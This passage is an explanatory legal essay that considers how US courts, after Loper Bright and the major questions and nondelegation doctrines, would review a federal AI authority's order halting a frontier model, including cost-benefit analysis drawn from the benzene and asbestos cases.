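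Martinez answered that Congress would want courts to find the best interpretation, as with any other statute. Kagan said that Congress knows judges are not competent to settle every question about AI, and would prefer to leave some to people who understand the technology, have to consult the public and report to an elected president. Martinez replied that Congress itself must set the rules for AI. He said it can delegate some policymaking discretion, but courts must interpret the law it has written.

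Two other justices tried to narrow the disagreement. Neil Gorsuch asked whether anything in Martinez's argument depended on judges deciding policy questions about AI, and Martinez said no. Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Congress could use words like "reasonable" or "appropriate", which would let an agency respond to conditions five or ten years later, and Martinez agreed. The same idea appeared in the majority opinion five months later. In her dissent, Kagan asked what rules would now constrain the development of AI and predicted that courts would play a commanding role.

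Kavanaugh's answer covers the gaps Congress can foresee. If legislators know they cannot define a dangerous capability, they can write "unreasonable risk" and leave the rest to the authority. His answer does not help with gaps nobody noticed, which were Kagan's main concern. A statute about "models" might fail to anticipate a service that combines hundreds of small ones, and its drafters would not have thought to add "as appropriate" after a word they considered plain. Paul Clement, who argued *Loper Bright* on the same day, gave broadband as an example of such a gap. The 1996 statute sorts services into two categories that fit modern broadband badly. Clement accepted that the problem was very hard but insisted that it had one right answer, which could not change from one day to the next.

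Clement also said that if the law gave no answer, he would "give the tie to the citizen" and not to the government. In an AI case, the "citizen" would nearly always be the developer, because standing rules prevent most people whom a model might harm from suing. In practice, his rule would therefore favour releasing models.

Kagan asked whether Congress could restore Chevron by statute, and Martinez thought that would be unconstitutional. The majority did not decide the point, because it relied on the APA, not the Constitution. Congress could therefore try telling courts to accept the authority's reasonable readings of its own statute, though the first company to lose under such a clause would almost certainly challenge it.

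### One power, three drafts

The judge's decision in the example case depends on the wording of the grant. Suppose Congress had considered three shorter versions of the authority's power to halt.

If a statute says "The Authority may prohibit any dangerous model" without defining "dangerous", the judge has to decide whether the word covers harm that only a malicious user would cause, and whether a model must be more dangerous than those already on sale. Anthropic raised something like the second point in June 2026, when it said that the weaknesses behind its export order were common to other models. If the judge reads "dangerous" as "more dangerous than what is already available", a halt based on common weaknesses fails, and that reading binds the authority in later cases unless a higher court or Congress changes it. The authority's own reading gets only Skidmore weight, which is slight if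 the authority adopted it overnight. The judge would then review the test results more deferentially, since those are facts.

The government would argue that "dangerous" is a flexible word like "reasonable", so the authority may choose its meaning. A judge could accept or reject that argument. The statute in the example order is safer for the authority because it uses "unreasonable", which is very close to one of the words Roberts listed.

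**"The Authority may prohibit any dangerous model, as the Authority determines."** This wording looks much more like an express delegation. The judge would ask whether Congress made the grant, what its limits are and whether the authority explained its decision. The authority could decide that a model is dangerous if it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and a judge who would have set a different threshold would have to accept that decision. But the authority could not call a model dangerous because its maker had criticized the president, since no meaning of the word covers that.

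Unlike this draft, the nuclear law tells the commission to define its phrase by regulation. If the AI statute did the same, an overnight halt would be lawful only if the authority had already issued the definition. "As the Authority determines" seems to let it define the term in the order itself, but then a record compiled in a few hours would have to justify both the definition and the halt. The wording is also close to the "deem" language that precluded APA review in *Webster v. Doe*. Congress could avoid the argument that the determination is unreviewable by adding that courts may review it.

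If the statute says "The Authority may prohibit any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations," Congress has set the threshold itself. A judge would cancel a halt on a model trained with less computation, however alarming its test results. If the model used more, the authority could halt it without finding it dangerous, but would still have to explain why it used that power against this model. The judge would have to decide whether "trained with" includes the computation used to produce artificial training data, because that is a question of what the statute means, while the size of the total is a matter of evidence.

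A numerical threshold protects companies from a hostile president better than the other two drafts do, but it is the worst of the three at catching a small model with an unexpected ability. Congress could combine the drafts by using a threshold to decide which models need testing, letting the authority revise that threshold by regulation, and using the "unreasonable risk" standard only for halts. The authority would then have discretion where the facts change fastest, and developers would know in advance whether they had to submit to it.

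### How often agencies win

The law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker read 1,330 federal appeals court opinions from 2003 to 2013, when Chevron was still in force. According to the Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts*, agencies in those cases won 77.3 percent of the time when courts applied Chevron, 56.0 percent under Skidmore and 38.5 percent when courts gave no deference. When courts reached Chevron's second step, agencies won 93.8 percent of the time.

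Goodwin and Holm, of the Center for Progressive Reform, a group sympathetic to regulation, counted 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They recorded a win for the agency whenever the court accepted its reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

| How the court treated the statute | Period | Agency's reading prevailed |
|---|---|---|
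| Applied Chevron | 2003–2013 | 77.3% |
| Applied Skidmore | 2003–2013 | 56.0% |
| Gave no deference | 2003–2013 | 38.5% |
| All decisions after *Loper Bright* | 2024–2025 | 57% (52 of 91) |
| Found a delegation to the agency | 2024–2025 | 89% (16 of 18) |
| Found the best reading of an ambiguous term | 2024–2025 | 55% (27 of 49) |
| Found the term unambiguous | 2024–2025 | 21% (4 of 19) |
| Followed a Chevron-era precedent | 2024–2025 | 100% (5 of 5) |

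Agencies now win about as often as they used to under Skidmore. When a court finds a delegation, they win almost as often as they once did at Chevron step two. Without the 18 cases in which courts found a delegation, their success rate is 49 percent. Skidmore made little difference. Courts used it in 15 of the 49 cases about ambiguous terms, and agencies won eight, close to their rate in the whole group.

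These win rates don't show that the right words raise an agency's chances from about half to nine in ten. Merrill points out that judges who wanted to uphold an agency may have been more likely to cite Chevron, and a judge today who finds an agency's position sensible may likewise be readier to find a delegation. The group of delegation cases is also small. Still, the gap is large enough that a drafter would be foolish not to word a delegation carefully.

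Those 91 decisions are only part of the case law. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in the six months after the decision. In January 2026, a Justice Department lawyer said appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department has an interest in saying so because it defends those agencies in court.

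The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) accepts the 57 percent figure and welcomes it as a sign that judges are doing their job again. We can't tell from the figure whether that is right, because nobody knows how many of the rejected readings were wrong. Agencies can also still win without deference. When the herring rule went back to the federal court in Rhode Island, the judge upheld it without deferring to the agency, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review*, so the boats still had to pay for their monitors.

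### State courts

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal APA and does not bind state courts that review state agencies under state law. Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that some state courts had already refused to adopt *Chevron*. Florida's voters wrote a ban on such deference into the state constitution in 2018. New York's courts have long deferred to an agency on questions that call for its expertise, but decide plain questions of statutory meaning themselves. The same AI statute could therefore give a regulator more freedom in New York than in Florida.

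Loper Bright affects states when a federal agency argues that federal law displaces their AI laws, as the FTC has. Federal judges do not have to defer to the FTC's reading of its statute, so a state defending its AI regulator is on more equal terms than it might have been under Chevron.

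## The major questions doctrine and AI powers

The company's argument against the example order is that Congress did not delegate so large a decision in six vague words. This argument rests on the major questions doctrine, under which judges want clear authorization from Congress when an agency makes a decision of vast economic or political significance. They may reject a reading of the statute that would win an ordinary case. *Loper Bright* lets an agency choose what a word like "unreasonable" means, but an AGI authority may lose that freedom in its highest-stakes decisions. The risk is much greater if the authority relies on a statute that Congress wrote before frontier models existed.

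### What makes a question major

The leading case is *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to base pollution limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades it had chosen measures that made each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it chose a system that shifted production from coal to gas, wind and solar, and projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38 percent to 27 percent by 2030. Six justices held that the EPA had no such power. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the dictionary definition of "system" could cover this shift, but he required clear congressional authorization and found none.

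In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons for treating the EPA's Clean Power Plan as a major question, according to the official summary on Justia. The plan would have cost billions of dollars and closed dozens of coal plants. The EPA had found the power in an old and rarely used provision, and it had no traditional expertise in running the electricity grid. Congress had also considered and rejected similar carbon-trading programs several times. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court also struck down the Education Secretary's plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency.

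The law firm Venable (2026) lists the threshold for "vast" among the questions the Court has left open. Halting even one frontier model would probably qualify, because judges consider the power an agency claims as well as the single decision. A reading of the statute that lets the authority halt one model may let it halt every model on the market.

Clear authorization doesn't require Congress to name the exact power. In his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the case about President Trump's tariffs, Justice Kavanaugh drew four considerations from the earlier decisions:

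- whether the government is finding a new power in an old statute
- how earlier officials understood the statute
- whether the power matches the agency's mission and expertise
- whether the language is oblique or cryptic.

Justice Gorsuch accepted these as useful clues but not as a complete checklist. Two vaccine cases from January 2022 show how much the third can matter. The Court blocked a mandate that the federal workplace safety agency imposed on 84 million workers. But it allowed the health department to require vaccination for millions of health workers because the department already set safety rules for hospitals, even though its statute did not mention vaccines.

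### Gorsuch, Barrett and Kagan

Justice Gorsuch thinks the doctrine is a clear-statement rule: an agency loses unless Congress plainly granted the power, even if the agency has the more natural reading of the text. He bases this on Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and on old legal rules about agents who act for others. In an English case from 1786, a cutlers' company with broad statutory power to regulate its members seized badly made forks. Lord Mansfield ruled the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly granted so unusual a power. Gorsuch also worries that if a court wrongly finds that Congress gave a power away, the mistake is hard to reverse, because the president can veto any bill to take it back.

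Justice Barrett reaches similar results by reading words in context. In *Nebraska* she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says "make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days. Most people would think this went beyond the instruction, even if the children had fun. Barrett expects Congress to make the biggest policy choices itself, so she treats a vague phrase as weak evidence that it delegated one. But she would accept less obvious evidence of delegation than Gorsuch would. In the tariff case, she asked "who are we to get in the way?" if the Constitution lets Congress grant a power.

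Gorsuch replied that the babysitter example works only because the babysitter is an agent. If one parent left the children with the other, the same trip might be fine.

Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, objected to the doctrine itself. She described it as a special rule that had appeared by magic and let the Court override broad grants of power that Congress had meant to make. In her view, legislators delegate because they know they lack the necessary knowledge. She would instead interpret statutes with the ordinary tools, including common sense about how Congress usually delegates.

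The three approaches could produce different results in an AI case. Suppose a statute lets the authority "prohibit" a model, and the authority orders independent websites to delete their downloadable copies. Gorsuch would probably want the statute to mention third parties. Barrett might accept the order because the ban would achieve little if anyone could still download the model, and Kagan probably would too.

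### The tariff case and national security

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate . . . importation". President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, and the government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. The majority reasoned that Congress never uses "regulate" to grant a power to tax, and that no president had read the act that way in almost fifty years.

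Of the six justices in the majority, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the tariffs failed under ordinary statutory interpretation. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, who dissented, accepted the doctrine but found clear authorization. They pointed out that President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971 and an appeals court had upheld it under an earlier law with the same wording.

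The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". That seems right for foreign affairs but not for domestic regulation. The dissenters have not abandoned the doctrine, and Kavanaugh described himself as a strong proponent of it. Six justices, including the dissenters, would still require an agency to show clear congressional authorization for any vast new power it claimed over American companies.

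Kavanaugh argued, as an alternative ground, that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. He reasoned that Congress often gives presidents broad discretion over foreign threats on purpose, so judges should not assume otherwise. Roberts rejected this exception for tariffs because the government conceded that presidents have no peacetime tariff power of their own, but he left open whether it covers other foreign affairs powers. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the president has independent constitutional authority, such as command of the armed forces.

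No position on the doctrine has a majority, but in an AI case under a national security statute, six justices might read the statute without it. Three would probably think the doctrine did not apply, and three more do not use it anywhere. The government could still lose, as it did in the tariff case.

Much would then depend on what counts as national security. Gorsuch warned that climate change and COVID-19 also had consequences abroad, and the same is true of almost any powerful AI model. The export controls behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic are a fairly clear foreign affairs measure. A domestic licensing law is a much weaker candidate, even if foreign spies want to steal the models. The government also cannot argue that AI is too important for the usual rule, because Roberts wrote that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine" and refused to exempt emergency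 statutes.

### An old statute and a new subject

A reporting duty is the closest the United States has come to the dangerous case. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry toward military needs. In October 2023 President Biden invoked it in an executive order on AI. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the duty.

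The reporting duty would probably have survived a court challenge, although critics argued that a law about wartime production could not cover the safety of commercial software. The act expressly lets presidents collect information, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and the Commerce Department had surveyed industries under it for decades. The duty applied to only a handful of companies and did not block any releases. It was most vulnerable because it required continuous reports on safety tests, which went well beyond the usual survey of an industry's capacity.

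A halt under the same act would be much harder to defend. The act also lets presidents "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre is a facility, so the president may allocate computing power away from a dangerous model. The words can have that meaning, just as "system" could have the meaning the government gave it in *West Virginia*. But presidents have used this power to ration scarce supplies, and nobody in 1950 would have understood it as a power to decide which software is safe. Judges would also notice that Congress has not enacted senators' proposals to license AI. The government's best chance of winning would be to invoke the national security exception.

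If Congress creates an AGI authority, most of these difficulties disappear.

| | Reporting duty of 2023 | Halt under the 1950 act | Halt under a new AI statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power in an old statute | Partly | Yes | No |
| Past practice | Decades of industry surveys | Rationing of scarce supplies | None yet |
| Match with expertise | Good | Doubtful | Good |
| Language | Expressly covers collecting information | Covers a halt only if "allocate" stretches | Expressly covers halts |

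The halted company's complaint about six vague words would therefore probably fail. Those words describe when the authority may act. Its power to act comes from the rest of the clause, which lets it "prohibit any model", and statutes are rarely clearer than that. Gorsuch wrote that the tariff statute would have passed his test without the word "tariff" if Congress had used an equally specific phrase.

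The doctrine would become a problem again if the authority moved beyond halting individual models, for example by deciding that large models are inherently risky and ordering the whole industry to switch to small ones. That would resemble the EPA's move from requiring cleaner plants to requiring a different energy supply, and a judge could reasonably ask whether a power over "any model" includes a power to redesign the industry.

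Justice Kavanaugh thought it absurd that a president could block all imports from China but not impose a $1 tariff on them. The majority answered that a tax is a different kind of power, not a milder form of a ban. An authority that can halt a model therefore should not assume it can let the model stay on sale in return for a share of the revenue, or fund its inspectors with a levy on computing power. Congress would have to provide for the money separately.

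### How much Congress may give away

Even an express grant of power can be unconstitutionally broad. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its legislative power, so it must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have rarely enforced this requirement strictly. As the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI) notes, the Supreme Court has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. The Court last struck down a federal statute for excessive delegation in 1935.

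*Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) confirmed the lenient approach. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telecommunications carriers and spend them on making service widely available. The challengers argued that this was an unlimited power to tax. The Court upheld the scheme six to three, SCOTUSblog reports. Justice Kagan's opinion held that Congress had given enough guidance on how much the FCC could raise and what it could buy.

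In the opinion, the Court also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when it concerns something narrow, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. An AGI authority might well have that reach, so Congress might have to give it more guidance. The three dissenters, Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, would presumably be harder to satisfy. Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, suggested that broad grants to independent agencies raise greater constitutional concerns, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation reports. *Slaughter* largely removes that concern for a federal AI regulator, because the president can now dismiss its leaders.

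A power to address "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. "Catastrophic" excludes minor harms, and "unreasonable" is no vaguer than phrases the Court has already upheld. A power to "take any action the Authority considers necessary concerning AI" might not survive. It would help under the major questions doctrine because it leaves little doubt that Congress meant to delegate broad power, but it gives courts no limit to enforce.

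Congress can satisfy both doctrines by naming the powers plainly and limiting when the authority may use them. It could list the factors that make a risk unreasonable, such as the cost of a halt and whether similar models are already available, and define "catastrophic" with a number. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

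### Does AI always outrun Congress?

The cases suggest that an agency may still have clear authority to apply an AI law to new developments, even though AI can change within months and Congress may not revisit a statute for decades. The EPA lost because it claimed a new kind of power, even though coal plants were not new. The health department won its vaccine case because requiring precautions in hospitals was its ordinary work, even though nobody had foreseen the virus when Congress wrote the statute. An authority that has always tested and halted models could do the same to a model with an ability nobody imagined, provided the statute covers models in general and not just a list of known dangers.

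The claim is more convincing when the danger arises outside the activity Congress chose to regulate. If the statute requires a licence to "release" a model, a company might keep its strongest model unreleased and use it only inside its laboratories. Extending the licence requirement to internal use would be a large step, and the authority would probably lose.

A second problem is that the doctrine makes judges suspicious of powers that have long gone unused. Roberts held it against President Trump that, in almost fifty years, no president had imposed a tariff under the statute he invoked. Kavanaugh answered that a president does not lose an emergency power by not using it. That reasoning suits an AGI authority well, since it would ideally go decades without having to halt anything. But Kavanaugh was in dissent, so the authority would be wise not to rely on his argument. An early regulation,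 which already helps under *Skidmore*, could also record what the authority thinks its power to halt includes, without halting any model.

Congress could also make the authority's powers expire every few years unless renewed, as it does with parts of the Defense Production Act, which it has renewed dozens of times. Each renewal would let legislators update the text and make it harder for a company to argue that the statute is outdated. But a divided Congress might miss the deadline and leave the authority with no power to halt anything.

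## How courts test technical reasoning and demand numbers

An agency with clear legal power can still lose in court if it explains its decision badly. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, also called hard look review, judges compare the agency's stated reasons with the administrative record. Bolinder (2026) argues in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that a judge may not skip the statute and go straight to the agency's reasoning. For the example order, the judge would first decide what "unreasonable risk" covers, then whether the overnight reasoning supports the halt.

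### Seatbelts and airbags

The test took its modern form in the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit all new cars, by model year 1984, with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which work without any action by the passenger. In 1981, after a change of president, the department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cancelled the requirement. It had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but the industry now planned automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could detach most of those belts and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on enough extra safety to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

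The Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary. Justice Byron White wrote that a judge may not substitute his own judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if its conclusion is too implausible to be explained by a difference of opinion or by the agency's expertise. The judge may not supply a reason the agency did not give, but he will uphold an unclear decision if he can follow the agency's reasoning.

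NHTSA's worst mistake was that its statement never discussed requiring airbags, the obvious response if detachable belts didn't work. The agency still considered airbags effective. White did not expect agencies to study every alternative anyone could imagine, but airbags were already part of the standard that NHTSA was cancelling. The agency had also dismissed non-detachable belts by grouping them with a device that drivers hated, which stopped the car from starting, although the belts did not interfere with driving.

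The evidence on detachable belts was harder to judge. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the drivers with automatic belts had mostly chosen them and their cars would not start unless the belts were fastened. The Court accepted this because judging how far a field study generalizes falls within the agency's expertise. But NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Once reattached, an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so people who wore a belt only occasionally might end up wearing one most of the time. White wrote that the agency could cancel a rule because of serious uncertainty, but that reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" was not enough to justify doing so.

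In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. Four of them thought the agency had said enough about detachable belts, and in a passage that Pierce (2026) discusses, Justice William Rehnquist added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise its rules. The majority required a reasoned analysis for any change of course. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) later softened this requirement. An agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must acknowledge the change, and it must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings or upsets people who relied on the old policy. If the president can replace an AGI authority's leaders, a new president may want the authority to take a stricter or looser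 view of AI risk. A court will allow that change, but the authority must still account for its earlier test results.

The example order would have to address the evidence against a halt, such as a test the model passed, and any obvious less restrictive measure. Such measures are realistic, since the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models once the company accepted security conditions. No judge would expect engineers to have studied every option in one night. But if the authority had approved a set of safeguards for the same model a month earlier and did not mention them in the order, the omission would look much like NHTSA's failure to address airbags.

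The plaintiffs in *State Farm* were insurers, who pay for crash injuries and so save money when cars are safer. They could therefore challenge a decision to relax a safety rule. Few members of the public could bring a similar challenge if an AGI authority approved a dangerous model. An insurer that covers hospitals against cyberattacks might be able to, but it would still have to show that the approval was likely to increase the claims it pays.

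The ruling eventually led to safer cars. The Justice Department later told the Supreme Court that the Transportation Department had adopted a new rule requiring automatic protection in all new cars, after a four-year phase-in beginning in September 1986. NHTSA had estimated in 1980 that such systems would save about 9,000 more lives a year once every car had them, so each year of delay meant more deaths.

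### One unanswered comment

The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows how much can depend on an agency's response to a single public comment. The EPA announced that it intended to reject 23 states' plans for keeping their ozone pollution from drifting into other states. Before those rejections were final, it proposed one federal plan for all 23, with emission limits set at the point where spending more would achieve very little. As the majority read them, some comments warned that the EPA would have to redo its assessment if the plan ended up covering fewer than all 23 states. The EPA's final rule added a clause keeping the plan in force for whichever states remained. After the rejections became final, courts suspended them for 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

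Five justices blocked the plan for the remaining states that had sued, while the litigation continued. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the new clause proved the EPA knew about the concern, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". The agency had never said why limits designed for 23 states would still be cost-effective for 11. It published an explanation after oral argument, but the Court did not consider it, because the Clean Air Act confines judges to the record that existed when the rule was issued.

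Justice Barrett, in a dissent that three justices joined, examined the engineering carefully. She argued that the EPA had calculated its limits from nationwide data on each industry's equipment, so the number of states did not affect them. The closest the majority could find to a comment raising the issue was one sentence in a complaint about the order of the EPA's actions. If she was right, the Court suspended a technically sound plan because it lacked an explanation that nobody had clearly requested.

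Agencies won two other recent cases. In one, *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed limits on how many media outlets one company could own in a local market. Opponents said the change would reduce ownership by women and minorities. According to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021), the FCC had repeatedly asked for evidence on this and received very little. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* adds that the agency had admitted the gaps in its data. A unanimous Court upheld the change. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, the justices found that the agency had no general duty to commission its own studies, and asked only whether it had stayed within a "zone of reasonableness". The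 Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh quietly rephrased the arbitrary-and-capricious standard in FCC v. Prometheus* treats that phrase as a new and gentler statement of the test.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., faulted the Surface Transportation Board for not studying the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Justice Kavanaugh told courts not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about how deep a study should go (quoted in Farella Braun + Martel, *Reason Rules in Seven County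 SCOTUS Decision*). He used one word, "Deference", to sum up judicial review under the act (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025).

These rulings are more consistent than their tone suggests. The FCC had asked about the problem and admitted how little it knew, and the transport board had explained where its study stopped. By the majority's account, the EPA received a warning and answered a different question. The Court was nonetheless strict with an agency that restricted industry and lenient with two that helped it. Three cases are too few to show whether it favours industry, and both lenient rulings had the votes of every justice who took part. *Seven County* may also not apply widely, because the environmental act requires only a study, while an AI statute that requires a finding of risk demands more. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting”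 NEPA Decision* calls review under the environmental act a procedural cross-check.

For an AGI authority, *Ohio* is mainly a warning about general rules. Companies with good engineers would file hundreds of pages of technical objections to a testing threshold, and the authority would have to answer every important one. The overnight halt has no comment period, so its weak point is the authority's own reasoning.

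### The benzene case

So far the courts had required reasons. In some fields they have also required numbers, or something close to them.

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of harm well above 10 parts per million but very little evidence of harm below that level. But its general policy was to treat no exposure to a cancer-causing substance as safe unless somebody proved otherwise, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and around $200 million more in the first year to lower exposure for 35,000 workers. For 300 refinery workers, the cost came to $82,000 each.

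The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of the five justices who voted to strike it down. Under his reading of the statute, a workplace is "unsafe" only if it poses a significant risk, so OSHA had to show that exposure at the old limit of 10 parts per million posed such a risk before it could lower the limit. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate without offering its own.

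Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not "significant", but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will kill. Those figures differ by a factor of a million, and he left the agency to decide where between them to draw the line.

He also tried to keep the requirement from becoming a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, risking too much protection for workers rather than too little. It had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Since a one-in-a-thousand danger can be significant, the agency only had to show that the danger was probably that large, not that anyone would probably die.

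Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of Stevens's opinion, would have let an agency rely on expert opinion if it had good evidence that no known method yields a sensible number. But he also wanted costs to bear a reasonable relation to benefits, a question Stevens left undecided. Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote on a separate theory, thought Congress had avoided the central question of whether to disregard "the statistical possibility of future deaths" because preventing them costs money, and had unconstitutionally left it to OSHA.

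In 1987 OSHA again set the limit at 1 part per million, this time supporting it with a risk assessment, so workers got the same protection about nine years later than under the original rule.

### Costs against benefits

Asbestos was a more extreme case, because nobody doubted that it kills. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban nearly all products that contained it. The agency estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life.

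In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act covered chemicals that pose "an unreasonable risk" and required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would adequately protect people. The EPA had compared a total ban only with taking no further action under the act. The judges wanted it to start with the mildest measure, such as warning labels, and work out the costs and benefits of each step before reaching a ban. They noted that banning almost any product would make the world safer. They also faulted the EPA for ignoring the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which also cause cancer.

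The part of the ruling most important for AI concerns benefits the EPA had not counted. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA replied that it had counted only the lives saved in the next 13 years and that many more would be saved later. The judges answered that unquantified benefits may tip a close case but are not a "trump card" that can justify any cost. The EPA could have counted benefits over a longer period but chose not to.

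In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court ruled against the EPA because the agency had refused to consider cost at all. Its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year, and it could value the direct benefits at only $4 million to $6 million a year. Counting the reductions in soot and sulphur from the same equipment raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. Whether the benefits exceeded the costs therefore depended on which benefits were counted. The majority did not decide whether the additional benefits should count, and said that the EPA did not need to put a monetary value on every advantage and disadvantage.

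Judges have been most demanding in finance. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that let some long-term shareholders put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot papers. The statute required the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider effects on efficiency and competition. The judges held that the commission had neither estimated what companies would spend on opposing such candidates nor explained why it couldn't. They were also unpersuaded by its studies on whether such candidates improve companies. Their rejection of the studies is hard to reconcile with *State Farm*, where the Supreme Court left the weighing of studies to the agency.

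Most of these demands for numbers came from the particular statutes involved. Arbitrary-and-capricious review on its own requires much less, as *Prometheus* confirmed. But the statute behind the example order forbids "an unreasonable risk", the same phrase the toxic substances law uses, so a company's lawyers would quote the asbestos ruling.

### The example order in numbers

Suppose that halting the model costs the company and its customers $500 million, and that the pandemic testers fear someone will start with its help would kill 100,000 Americans. Federal agencies usually value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, the pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage. If the halt removes the danger completely, its expected benefit is the chance of the pandemic multiplied by $1 trillion.

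| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided | Expected benefit | Cost per life saved | Risk to each American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $500,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $1 billion | $5 million | 3 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $100 million | $50 million | 3 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $10 million | $500 million | 3 in a billion |

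The halt's benefits exceed its cost if the chance is above 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 100 the benefit is 20 times the cost, and at 1 in 100,000 the cost is 50 times the benefit. At 1 in 10,000, the cost per life saved is about the same as in the asbestos pipe ban, which the Fifth Circuit considered indefensible. Changing the estimated chance alone can make the order clearly justified or clearly unjustified.

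The last column shows why the illustrations in the benzene case are a poor guide here. Even a 1 in 100 chance of 100,000 deaths exposes each American to a risk of only 3 in a million, far below Stevens's one in a thousand. He was thinking about workers who each face a steady danger, whereas a catastrophe exposes everyone to a small chance of dying together. A judge who looked only at individual risk would miss the thousand expected deaths.

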